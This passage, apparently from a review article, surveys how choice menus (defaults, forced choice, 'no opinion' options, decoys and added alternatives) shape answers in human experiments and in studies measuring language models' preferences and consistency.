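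Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects in studies where the default came across as a recommendation, which supports this explanation. The explanation could also account for some of the failures, because a recommendation from someone people distrust may put them off. According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, telling people about a nudge does not make it less effective, but its effect does depend on whether they already wanted the nudged option. A strong default effect may therefore be evidence of a weak preference. It could equally come from someone with a considered preference who defers to advice, so the size of the effect alone does not measure how firmly a person prefers an option.

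### Letting people choose nothing

Most decoy and compromise experiments made people pick something, while shoppers can walk away. In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice*, Dhar and Simonson (2003) added an option to buy nothing. This weakened the compromise effect, strengthened the decoy effect and reduced the relative share of options that were average on every feature. Their explanation is that people who are unsure what they want pick a middling option only when they have to choose something. A target that clearly beats a decoy is easier to defend, so it loses a smaller share of its buyers to the option to buy nothing. That option draws disproportionately from middling options, contrary to Luce's rule, so a forced choice makes these safe options look more popular than they would be in a shop.

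The same problem arises in surveys that estimate the value of public goods, for example by asking whether a household would vote for an environmental program that raised its taxes. In *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* (1998), Carson, Hanemann and colleagues gave some respondents a third answer, "would not vote". When they counted those answers as votes against, the vote split and the estimated value of the program were the same as in the version without the third answer. Most of the abstainers would evidently have voted against the program if they had not been offered the third answer, so dropping them from the data would have made the program look more popular than it was.

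In a *dictator game*, one player, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5 to share. When dictators could only give or keep, 71% gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other player, 35% gave something, and when they could take up to $5, only 10% did. Every gift possible before was still possible, so a person who would rather give $2 than keep everything has no obvious reason to stop giving when taking is also allowed.

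One explanation is that the available options change what each act means. Giving nothing looks mean when it is the worst thing a player can do, but decent when the player could have taken the stranger's money. In *Dictator Game Giving* (2008), Bardsley also found that people gave less when they could take. He suggested that gifts in the standard game may be partly an artefact, because people who are handed money and a list of possible gifts work out that the experiment is about giving. On that view, the standard game measures how people respond to an implied request, and the gifts are weaker evidence of how much they care about strangers.

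*What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006) offered dictators $9 to leave a $10 game. If they left, the other player would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. About a third accepted, although they could have stayed and kept all $10. When the other player would never know about the game either way, almost nobody gave up $1 to leave. The people who left were therefore paying to avoid disappointing someone. A researcher who knew only that they had left might have concluded that they disliked the task or wanted the $9.

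In *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences* (2012), Lazear, Malmendier and Weber found that 74% of people shared money when they had to play a sharing game, but fewer than a third did when they could avoid it. Many of the original sharers had apparently given reluctantly. Raising the amount of money available to players mainly brought back the people who had shared least, so it did little to restore sharing.

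### The dispute over "no opinion"

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a middle or "no opinion" answer. To test the effects, Schuman and Presser (1981), in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, asked random parts of national samples different versions of the same question. Asking people whether they had an opinion typically raised the share who said they had none by 20 points or more, but the balance between the two sides usually stayed about the same among everyone else. Adding a middle answer, such as keeping a policy as it is, also drew many people without changing the ratio between the sides much. These results fit Luce's rule better than the shopping experiments do, although there were exceptions.

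The best argument for offering "no opinion" comes from questions that hardly anyone can answer. Schuman and Presser asked about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a real but obscure bill. About three in ten people gave an opinion when the question did not mention having no opinion, compared with about one in ten when it did. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), Bishop, Oldendick and colleagues asked about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. About a third of the people who were not offered a "no opinion" option took a side.

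Such answers aren't necessarily random, because a person who has never heard of a bill can guess its purpose from its name and respond according to a general attitude, such as trust in the government. The answer then reflects that attitude rather than an opinion about the bill. It might even be fairly stable, since the same name would prompt the same guess next time.

Jon Krosnick made the opposing case in *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991). To answer carefully, a respondent has to interpret the question, search memory for relevant information, combine it into a judgment and match that judgment to one of the answers on offer. People who are unwilling or unable to do all this may settle for an answer that is good enough, which Krosnick called *satisficing*. In mild cases, they go through the steps carelessly and take the first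 acceptable answer. In severe cases, they skip the search and the judgment, and endorse the status quo, give every item the same rating, pick at random or say "don't know". Satisficing becomes more likely as questions get harder and as respondents have less ability or motivation.

If this is right, a "no opinion" answer can hide opinions that people would have reported with a little more effort. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) tested the idea with nine experiments in three household surveys. People chose the option more often when they had little education, had put little effort into their answers, or answered in secret rather than aloud. They also chose it more often later in the questionnaire. Offering the option did not make the remaining answers more consistent over time, although it should have if it had mainly removed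 empty answers.

The two sides' findings are compatible. Questions about obscure and invented laws show that forcing a choice can produce opinions where there are none. Krosnick and colleagues show that on more ordinary topics, many people who choose "don't know" could have given an answer about as reliable as anyone else's. A "don't know" option is therefore most useful when respondents may know nothing about the subject, and it loses the most usable answers when they have views that take some effort to work out. "Don't know" can also mean that a person has no view, is torn between two views, finds the question unclear or would rather not say. Asking separately how certain people are, or how much they care, distinguishes some of these cases while still collecting an answer.

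### What carries over to language models

Fatigue should matter much less for language models than for people, because researchers usually ask each question in a new conversation. Krosnick's argument that people choose "no opinion" to save effort therefore does not apply directly. But behavior that looks like satisficing can have other causes. GPT-4o repeated the first letter when the car and the money were close in value, and several small models always took the first hotel room. Models might also overuse a neutral answer because their training rewarded noncommittal replies. Survey researchers check whether the remaining answers become more consistent when "no opinion" is offered, and that check works in either case.

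Results from experiments with money carry over less well to language models. Dana's participants' exits were informative because they gave up a real dollar to leave. A model told that leaving will cost it a dollar loses nothing, so its answer is weak evidence of how much it values leaving. The effects that depend on how people interpret the options may still carry over. A model trained on human writing could learn that a list of possible gifts implies a request to give, or that a chance to take money makes keeping one's own look respectable.

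The same distinction applies to defaults. A model has no form to fill in and no possessions to lose, so two of the usual reasons people keep a default don't apply. It can still treat a preselected option as a recommendation from whoever wrote the prompt, and developers train chat models to do what users seem to want. If it does, a default effect would be evidence of deference and wouldn't show which option the model prefers.

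Decoys work best on people when products are described as short lists of numbers, and many prompts for language models use this format. A decoy effect found that way may not extend to options described in ordinary prose. Models' training data also probably included accounts of the famous decoy experiments, so reusing the original beers and televisions could test recall. New products and numbers would make a better test.

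Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can give one model both menus thousands of times without it remembering the earlier questions. Huber and colleagues had to wait two weeks before asking the same students again, and some students still seem to have repeated their old answers. The percentages also mean something different. A decoy that moves 9% of a group of students may have changed a few people's minds completely and left everyone else's alone, whereas a 9-point shift in one model's answers is a change in a single chooser's probabilities. The usual objection that different people have different tastes therefore does not apply to the model.

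## Experiments that add a neutral or abstaining answer

In an early experiment on language models, modeled on survey research on people, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*) started from multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked US adults. They wrote 126 pairs of questions in which one version added "don't know" to a scale that already had a middle answer, and another 126 pairs in which one version left out the middle answer. Nine models answered each version 50 times.

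People with no view tend to split between the middle answer and "don't know" when both are available, and to pick the mildest remaining answers when the middle one is removed. None of the nine models consistently matched the human pattern across these changes and three others involving wording and order. All nine also changed their answers significantly when the questions had typos or scrambled letters, which people mostly ignore. Removing the middle answer did push chat models toward the mild answers, usually more than it pushed base models, which had no training on human feedback.

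These models are much less capable than current ones, but the typos are still a useful control. If a few misspelled words move a model's answers by ten points, a ten-point shift after adding "don't know" as an option is not evidence that the new option mattered.

### Sixteen values and the chance to say "it depends"

Mahajan and colleagues studied how neutral answers affect a whole ranking of values. They used 16 values drawn from the published principles of Anthropic and OpenAI, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To measure stated preferences, they asked 24 models which of two values should generally take priority. Every pair appeared in both orders and in five wordings, which made 1,200 questions per model.

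The revealed preferences come from choices in 3,000 dilemmas, taken from an existing collection called AIRiskDilemmas. In each dilemma, the model plays an AI system, for instance one that monitors a clinical trial, and chooses between two actions. Each action is labeled with the values that support it. Choosing an action counts as a win for its values and a loss for the other action's values. The Elo system, best known from chess, turns these wins and losses into a rating for each value.

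The team then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Both kinds of question had a forced version and an expanded version that added the neutral answers.

Models used the neutral answers heavily. On the stated questions, they gave them between 48.2% and 100% of the time. In the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly still picked an action, while the 8B versions of Mistral 3 answered neutrally almost every time. The menu had a large effect on how well the two rankings agreed:

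| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings | Correlation of agreement with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 |
| Expanded | Forced | Higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

The last column covers the 16 models that have a score on a general capability index. With only forced questions, there is no sign that more capable models act more in line with their stated values. Adding neutral answers to the questions about stated values gives some evidence that they do, but it is not robust, because a different measure of correlation gave 0.42, which was not statistically significant.

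### What discarding the neutral answers does

The team built both rankings only from answers that picked a side, which partly explains both the rise and the collapse. When a model has to choose between two values it barely distinguishes, its answer may depend on the wording or on which value comes first. A neutral option removes many of these answers, so the stated ranking is based on pairs where the model has a clear preference. The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 is therefore good evidence that Llama's firm stated priorities predict its forced decisions, but much weaker evidence about its other priorities.

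Discarding neutral answers can also distort a ranking. Mahajan and colleagues ranked the stated values by win rate, the share of a value's comparisons that it wins, excluding neutral answers. Suppose truthfulness wins 14 of its 15 comparisons (93%), while creativity beats adaptability and gets neutral answers against every other value. Creativity then has a win rate of 100% and ranks above truthfulness because of a single win over a weak opponent. This is another case of selective abstention, but here pairs of values drop out instead of choosers.

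When a model gives very many neutral answers, few decisions remain for ranking its values. The team excluded models that answered neutrally more than 99% of the time, but a model that did so in 98% of the dilemmas would have stayed in, and its 16 values would have been ranked on about 60 decisions. A ranking based on so few decisions would correlate weakly with almost any other, even if the model's priorities had not changed. One could check this by randomly deleting as many forced answers as there were neutral ones and recalculating the correlation. If it also fell to near zero, lost data would be enough to explain the collapse in correlation.

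Mahajan and colleagues say that excluding neutral answers affects their results, and they recommend that future studies model these answers. One way is to use a statistical model that treats ties as data. They cite Krosnick's work on surveys as a precedent for excluding neutral answers, although he argued that people who choose them often do have opinions.

The high rate of neutral answers is more informative than the near-zero correlation, but it is also hard to interpret. One of the options read "It depends / I cannot decide", which a model could choose either because its ranking varies with the circumstances or because it has no ranking. The neutral answers were also always listed last, so their position may have affected how often models chose them.

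The team also tried to bring each model's choices in the dilemmas closer to its stated ranking by putting that ranking in its instructions and telling it to follow the order strictly. Agreement rose modestly for a few small models and fell for many others, including the Claude models. An earlier study by Liu and colleagues had improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six, so the problem may be the length of the list rather than a fault in the ranking.

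### A ranking that survived

Adding a neutral or abstaining answer can also leave a ranking almost unchanged. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or organization, and asked about a disputed detail, such as the person's nationality. Each table named an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media account as its source. Because a model might favor one answer for other reasons, the researchers measured how much the answer's probability changed when the sources were added. Under forced choice, most models favored government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts.

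The team then added a third answer, "Can't be answered". Eleven of the 13 models ranked the sources in the same order as before, and none produced a circular ranking.

The strength of this evidence depends on the model, because models differ widely in how readily they abstain on factual questions. Before the sources appeared, the average probability of the new answer ranged from 0.2% in two of the OLMo 2 models to 59.4% in Qwen2.5 32B. Seven of the 13 models gave it less than 3%, so in practice they were choosing among nearly the same answers as before. The other six gave it between 9% and 59%. Only two models changed their ranking, so at least four of these six kept theirs, and the evidence of stability comes mainly from them.

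The method used by Schuster and colleagues probably helped preserve the ranking. They read the probabilities directly, so even when a model gave 59% to "Can't be answered", they could still compare the two other answers. Mahajan and colleagues recorded only the answer each model gave, so a neutral answer removed the whole comparison. Four kinds of source are also easier to rank than 16 values, and Schuster and colleagues had 7,440 pairs of tables to rank them with. But a ranking of four can stay the same even when the odds between the answers change a lot, so the result is far from confirming Luce's rule.

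### Two kidney studies with opposite results

How often a model answers neutrally depends heavily on what the question is about. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in one or more of age, drinking habits and number of dependents. When flipping a coin was also an option, people chose it across the whole range of cases, but models hardly ever did. Among the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less than people did, and its answers had also varied the most when it had to pick a patient.

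The team then replaced the coin with other answers, including "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". Some models' answers changed with the wording, but neutral answers stayed rare.

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, who had all worked on that study, found nearly the opposite in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026). They described two patients who were alike except that one had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs. That patient had since stopped, and the doctor expected both to do equally well after a kidney transplant. In the human sample, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient without that history. The 12 models, tested in 19 configurations, chose "decide randomly" in 82.6% of trials.

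To see whether the wording mattered, the team repeated the question with five of the models. The models chose the third option in 79.3% of trials when it read "decide randomly", 77.8% when it read "leave it to chance" and 73.5% when it read "flip a coin", but only 59.1% when it read "decline to choose". Two of the five picked the third option every time under every wording, so the other three must have picked it in nearly two thirds of trials when it read "decide randomly" and in under a third when it read "decline to choose".

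The difference makes sense because a lottery gives someone the kidney, while declining to choose leaves it unassigned. Neither answer ranks one patient above the other, but a model can have good reason to accept one and reject the other. A researcher who calls both "neutral" and reports a single rate would miss this difference.

Wording can't explain the contrast with the earlier study, however, since "flip a coin" was rare in that study and common in the later one. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between the patients. Models used age and dependents, which are widely accepted grounds for choosing between patients, but would not use past behavior, the only difference between patients in the later study.

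Results from another part of the same study fit this explanation. The team asked a similar question about hip replacements. Smoking makes infection and slow healing more likely after this surgery, which gives a medical reason to prefer the nonsmoker. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning had always chosen the lottery for kidneys, but it picked the nonsmoker for hip replacements in 85% of trials. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also without extended reasoning, increased its choice of the nonsmoker from 33% to 73%. But most other models changed little, and the average change across models was not statistically significant.

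In the main experiment, each model worked through many similar cases in one conversation and could see its earlier answers. When the team asked each question in a fresh conversation, the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%. Random choices were still the majority, but the single-conversation format apparently accounted for about 19 points of the original figure. The earlier study also used a continuing conversation, so the format does not explain why its models rarely flipped the coin.

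The two studies also used mostly different models, and newer models may be more willing to choose a lottery. Running the same models on both sets of patients would show whether they are. Researchers could also start with the two otherwise identical patients and gradually widen the gap in their ages. If Hosseini and colleagues are right, models should choose the lottery less often as the gap grows.

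The models that chose the lottery rated it unfair to decide on the basis of the patient's habit, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9 for people, so they were not indifferent in the economist's sense. The team also examined the written reasoning or explanations of five configurations. In 97% of the trials where a model held the patient highly responsible and still chose the lottery, it acknowledged the responsibility in its text and then gave fairness as the reason to set it aside. These texts may not show what caused the answers, but they are consistent with the ratings. When models named a patient, they usually named the one without the habit, so a forced choice would probably have recorded a strong preference for that patient and missed the objection to acting on it.

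### "None of the above" when there is a right answer

Preferences have no correct answer, so the kidney studies cannot show whether models answer neutrally too often or too rarely. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) used problems with known answers in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. They gave four models the preferences of two groups of participants and several proposed ways of pairing them up. The models had to pick a proposal that met a given standard, for example that no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Sometimes none of the proposals met the standard.

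No model chose "none of the above" when the list included a valid pairing, but models also chose it too rarely when every pairing was invalid. Without that option, they picked an invalid pairing even more often instead of pointing out that nothing on the list qualified.

Models made the opposite error when they had to work out a pairing themselves. Once the instructions allowed them to report that no solution existed, they caught more of the impossible cases but also declared many solvable ones impossible. On questions about incomplete rankings, adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognize the unanswerable ones, but it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option even when the question could be solved. A model that seldom abstains in one task may therefore abstain too much in another, and its abstention rate alone does not show whether it is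 abstaining too little or too much.

Some of the questions tested what models do when they have too little information to determine the answer. For example, if a person ranks apples first, then bananas, cherries and dates, the ranking does not settle whether they would rather have an apple and a date or a banana and a cherry. All four models almost always favored the bundle with the single best item, here the apple, usually without saying that they were making an assumption. They favored that bundle even when it had only one item and the other had 20. Their answers were consistent because the models supplied this rule themselves, not because the person's preferences implied it.

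### Simulated users who have no preference

Companies and social scientists sometimes have a language model play a customer or survey respondent. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this practice to test forced choice in a case where the model should have no preference. They described a user who liked or disliked risk, then had the model choose for the user between options such as a bright orange phone case and a gray one. Risk has nothing to do with color, so changing the user's attitude to risk should not change the choice.

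The description either left color out, stated a preference (such as strongly preferring muted finishes), or said the user had no consistent leaning. If the user was indifferent, the model could pick orange 80% of the time, as long as it did so for cautious and adventurous users alike. The team counted a scenario as a failure if the probabilities differed by more than 15 percentage points between the two groups.

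The five open models failed in 0% to 3.6% of 477 test scenarios when the description stated a color preference, and in 37.7% to 76.3% when it said that the user had no preference. When the choice shifted both with and without the statement of indifference, it nearly always shifted in the same direction, so the failures were not random.

When asked what the description said about the user's preference, the models usually answered correctly. In 515 of 800 tests on a separate set of questions, they were at least 90% accurate about the user's indifference, but their choices still shifted by more than the threshold. Checking only that a model can repeat the description would therefore miss the problem.

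Irrelevant details of the options can distort an experiment about something else. In one experiment, five models chose between a volatile fund and a stable one for a user with no color preference, after being told that the brochure colors were random. Changing the user from cautious to adventurous raised the probability of choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points when its brochure was vivid and the other was muted, but by 69.5 points when the colors were swapped. Three of the five models accounted for this gap.

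Ren and colleagues traced most of the unwanted influence to the step where the model compares the options and refers back to the description of the user's attitude to risk. Blocking that step cut the shift in color choices by 72% to 88%, but it also removed nearly all of the intended effect on choices about risk, because the model uses the same mechanism for both.

An obvious remedy is to let the model answer that the user is indifferent. When the team tried this, it either left the shifts large or, on the risk questions in OLMo 2 32B, reduced the response to risk to between 13% and 29% of its normal size. In that case, the model seems to have chosen the neutral answer on questions where it should have picked a side.

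### Does forced choice uncover preferences or create them?

Developers train chat models to avoid taking sides on many subjects. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, argue that this training makes models answer open questions evasively, and that a forced choice gets around it. They cite work by Bai and colleagues in which models trained to appear neutral still showed biased associations in forced comparisons. On this view, a neutral answer is a learned habit that hides a leaning, so an experiment that offers one can miss the leaning.

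In one study, eight models each made 20,000 choices between pairs of films, answering only "A" or "B". In 66% to 88% of direct comparisons, depending on the model, they chose critically acclaimed films with modest box-office returns over commercial hits that critics had ignored. The rankings were steady across separate runs, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.93. They were also steady when the question asked which film the model "preferred", "liked more" or found "closer to your taste", with correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. Between 4% and 13% of triples were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), compared with 25% for coin tosses.

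Arbitrary answers would not be this regular, although some of the regularity comes from running the models at temperature 0, which removes most of the noise. The answers may also reflect the films' reputations rather than the models' own preferences, since the strongest predictor of a film's score was its user rating on IMDb. When Jee and Shaw asked which film to recommend to a general audience, the new ranking correlated with the others at only about 0.3.

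Mahajan and colleagues' results are some of the best evidence that forced decisions reflect real preferences. When models were free to answer neutrally, the priorities they still expressed agreed fairly well with their forced decisions in the dilemmas. That agreement would be hard to explain if models mostly invented a preference when forced to decide. It is weaker evidence about the pairs on which the models stayed neutral, which are the ones in dispute.

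Training may also change how often a model answers neutrally without teaching it when to do so. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions about kidneys, in which the neutral answer was to flip a coin. None of the models had chosen the coin flip before training, and all of them chose it often afterward. But more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they didn't flip the coin in more than three quarters of the cases where the person had. A high rate of neutral answers may therefore reflect a model's training data and reveal little about which of its preferences are weak.

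The strongest evidence that forced choice creates preferences comes from the simulated users. The description said that these users had no color preference, and the models could report this correctly, but they still systematically favored one answer when given only two options. GPT-4o's habit of answering "A" whenever the car and the money were close in value is another example. The bundles of fruit are a third, although the models ranked those without being forced to.

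An association strong enough to tip a choice between two options is not necessarily a preference that would guide the model elsewhere. In the case of the simulated users, the models had presumably learned from human writing that adventurous people like bright colors, and the forced choice revealed this association. Defenders of forced choice could cite this as support for their method, but anyone who used the answers to find out what the user wanted would have gotten it wrong. The same could happen to someone who wants to know what the model itself prefers.

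To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to look at pairs on which a model answers neutrally when it can. They could present those pairs again as forced choices, in both orders and with irrelevant details changed, and check whether the answers predict what the model does when nobody asks for a preference, such as which of two films it mentions when it needs an example. A hidden leaning should stay the same through these changes and appear in the other task, while a manufactured one should vary with the order or the details and predict little. Pairs on which the model chooses a side even when it could answer neutrally would show how well a real preference predicts behavior in the other task.

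A consistent filler rule, like the one for bundles of fruit, could still pass much of this test. In a stricter version, researchers could invent a set of products and train one copy of a model to favor some of them, then to answer neutrally when asked. They would train a second copy only to answer neutrally. If forced choices recovered the ranking trained into the first copy and found no consistent ranking in the second, the case for forced choice would be much stronger. If the second copy's ranking were just as consistent, consistency would no longer count as evidence of a hidden preference.

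## Experiments that add further alternatives

Unlike a neutral answer, which lets a model avoid choosing between two options, a further alternative gives it something else to choose. A model with a stable ranking will pick a new option that it ranks above the original two, so this change in its answers is not a sign of instability. To test stability, researchers have to add an option that should rarely or never win, then check whether the odds between the original two stay the same, as IIA requires.

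### One more label on the list

The most carefully controlled test of this kind is *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, for which Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju made 299,463 calls to the commercial model Jev. Jev labeled short texts, such as messages to a bank, by their topic or by what the writer wanted. The results show how a model handles a list of options, but they are not direct evidence about preferences, because labels in a classification task are right or wrong.

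For each text, the team first offered only the correct label (A) and the wrong label to which Jev gave the highest probability (B). For a message asking where a new bank card is, A might be "card arrival" and B "card delivery estimate". They then added a third label, which could be a random banking label, a label similar to A, a label similar to B, a paraphrase of B, or a label from an unrelated subject such as sports news. The team tried each list of three in all six orders.

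Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical calls, so comparing them before and after adding the third label would show a shift even if the label had no effect. To correct for this, the team ran every list twice. They squared the change in the log-odds between A and B, subtracted the squared change that repeat calls alone would produce, averaged the results and took the square root. This gives the typical size of the shift, whatever its direction. They calculated it only for texts where the choice was close, the quarter for which Jev gave both A and B at least a 5% chance.

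Every kind of added label changed the odds, with typical shifts of 0.20 to 0.52 nats in the two main collections of texts. A nat is the unit of natural log-odds. A shift of 0.20 nats multiplies or divides the odds by 1.2, and a shift of 0.52 does so by 1.7. If Jev favored A over B by 2 to 1, or 67%, a shift of 0.52 would raise that to 77% or lower it to 54%. The banking messages gave these results:

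| Added label | Typical shift in close calls (nats) | Top answer changed, all messages |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20 | 5.6% |
| Random banking label | 0.20 | 5.8% |
| Similar to A | 0.31 | 5.3% |
| Similar to B | 0.32 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of B | 0.52 | 14.7% |

Repeating an identical call changed the top answer only 1% of the time.

The unrelated label is the most informative case because it took at most 0.1% of the probability, far too little to explain the shift in the odds between A and B by drawing choices away from either. Jev probably processes the whole list together, so that each option's score depends on the others. The top answer still usually stayed the same, so someone who needed only Jev's best guess would seldom notice the problem, but comparing its probabilities across different lists could be badly misleading.

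Labels similar to B took probability mainly from B, which moved the odds toward A by an average of 0.10 nats when the new label came last and 0.18 when it came first. Tversky's theory predicts this direction for options that share aspects. A decoy effect would have moved the odds toward B. But these labels were not designed to be clearly worse than B, so the result doesn't show that decoys have no effect on Jev.

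The paraphrase amounts to a copy test. Averaged over 547 close calls, the probabilities were:

| | A | B | Paraphrase of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 66% | 34% | none |
| Luce's prediction | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Prediction of elimination by aspects | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Jev | 64% | 24% | 12% |

With Jev, A lost little probability, which is much closer to what elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase received only a third of the probability it shared with B, instead of half, so Jev treated the two wordings as partial substitutes. The same could happen when a model ranks a list of outcomes. If one outcome appears twice in different words, its rival may lose little probability, but each wording will look weaker against that rival than it would alone.

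### Longer lists and separate scores

The distortion grew steadily as the list got longer. When the added labels came from unrelated subjects, the typical shift rose from 0.26 nats with four options to 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. A shift of 1 nat can turn a probability of 70% into 46% or 86%, depending on its direction. Added labels from the same subject had a smaller effect, reaching 0.80 nats with 255 options. Unrelated labels also tended to move the odds against the correct label, and they lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%.

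Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, repeated the test on Laya, a small open model of the same type. For each text, every longer list contained all the options from the shorter ones. Each doubling of the list raised the log-odds of the correct label over a fixed rival by 0.24 to 2.07 nats, depending on the questions and the version of the model. In Jev, by contrast, unrelated padding hurt the correct label. Researchers therefore could not correct for list length with one general formula.

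Khan and colleagues also used Laya's answers on pairs to predict its answers on longer lists. The predictions came within 4.7 percentage points of its actual accuracy but were off by 9 to 23 points on the probability of the correct answer. If preferences behave the same way, pairwise questions are a reasonable guide to which option a model will pick from a long list, but a poor guide to how often. The evidence comes from one family of models and from texts that another language model wrote and labeled.

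To remove the influence of the list, Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each label and compared the probabilities of "yes". Adding other labels then changed the ratio between A and B by at most 0.02 nats, even with 128 options. But the label with the highest probability of "yes" was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from a list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3% for separate questions and 84.9% for the list.

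Seeing the options side by side probably helps a model notice how they differ. Asking about each option separately removes that help along with the distortion. In a classification task, researchers can detect the loss because the model gives wrong answers, but preferences have no correct answers to check against. A researcher who switched to separate questions would therefore get steadier scores and might never notice that the model had become worse at telling the options apart.

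The team ran the same tests on two smaller models that handle options in opposite ways. Kev-4B scores each option separately, then rescales the scores to add up to 100%. Its odds moved by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats, but a paraphrase of B took a large share from A, much as Luce's rule predicts. It also lost the most accuracy on long lists, because every wrong option gets some of the total. Qwen3.5-4B-Base received all the options in an ordinary prompt, and the team used its probabilities for the option names. Adding one option shifted its odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats.

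This last method is the closest of the three to the way researchers usually measure preferences, so its instability is worrying. But the comparison is weak because the model was small, had no chat training and got only 54.9% of the close calls right when it had two options, barely better than guessing. Its odds may therefore shift more easily than those of a capable model with strong preferences.

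### A bad investment as the third option

Buchanan and Foster tested IIA on something closer to a preference, a model's attitude to financial risk. Twelve models chose between two portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (how widely returns vary). The researchers then added a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either. Unlike a decoy, this portfolio gives no reason to favor one of the original two over the other, because it is worse than both.

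If $D$ is the change in the log-odds between the original two portfolios, the score for one comparison is

$$I = \frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}}$$

A score of 1 means the odds stayed the same. The models' averages ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o at 0.301 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.503. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and a score of 0.920 means they changed by a factor of about 1.2.

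These scores make decisive models look worse than they are. If the third portfolio reduces a model's odds from a million to one to 100,000 to one, the model will still choose the same portfolio practically every time, but it scores only 0.18. Gemma's log-odds responded almost 40 times as strongly to differences between portfolios as Llama's did, which could account for much of the gap between their scores. Buchanan and Foster's training experiment supports this explanation. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but express it with different strengths, and the average score fell from 0.948 to 0.496 when the strength quadrupled. They estimated the odds for the GPT and Claude models from 50 answers per menu, so sampling noise alone would keep those scores below 1.

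Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that this instability matters only when two options are nearly tied. Other results support the claim that the order is stable. All twelve models favored a portfolio with a higher return and less risk whenever one was available, and circular choices were rare in most of them. The claim that the instability matters only for near-ties needs some care, because near-ties are common in the studies that rank hundreds of outcomes. Those studies also use the strength of preferences directly to calculate how much of one good a model would give up for another.

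The researchers suggest that sensitivity to the menu is closely related to sensitivity to an option's position, since several models with a strong position bias also had low scores. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed an extreme position bias when both portfolios were identical and still scored 0.802. Correcting for position may therefore not be enough to remove menu effects, and a model that passes one check should still be tested with the other.

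Their training experiment also shows that a model can fit pairs well and still score poorly when a third option is added. One version of Llama reproduced its target attitude to risk almost perfectly in two-option questions but scored only 0.355 when the bad portfolio appeared, compared with 0.920 for the original model. Another version, trained on the same target but with penalties for changing the odds when a third option appeared, scored 0.948. A study that used only pairs would have found nearly the same preference in both versions.

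### A survey answer that hardly gets used

Answers on a survey scale can affect each other in the same way. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of the question "How important is family in your life?" A model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important" when "not at all important" is also available. Removing "not at all important" might change those figures to 75% and 15%, even though that answer had received almost no probability. The odds of "very important" over "not very important" would fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

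Adding "not at all important" raises "very important" from 75% to 84%, which is more serious because it violates regularity as well as IIA. The answers on a scale define one another, but that wouldn't fully explain the result. Without "not at all important", "not very important" has to cover every low opinion. This would explain why it gains the missing answer's share, but not why it gains 8 points when the missing answer had almost no share. The figures are an illustration rather than an average over many questions, so they don't show how common the problem is.

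### Decoys

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) adapted the original decoy experiments on people, offering frying pans, phones, cars and real estate, each with a price and a quality rating. When the target was the more expensive option, adding a decoy made GPT-4 choose it more often by 38 percentage points, a clear violation of regularity. When the target was the cheaper option, the increase was 5 points and not statistically significant.

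The team argued that training models to follow instructions strengthens such biases, but their decoy results are mixed. In one Mistral model, instruction training raised the effect for expensive targets from 3 to 24 points. In Google's T5, the effect fell from 2 points to −18, apparently because the trained version already chose the expensive product nearly every time. A decoy could not raise that share much, and when the decoy cost even more, the model sometimes chose it instead. The original GPT-3 almost always picked the last option listed, so its scores are weak evidence about the effect of decoys.

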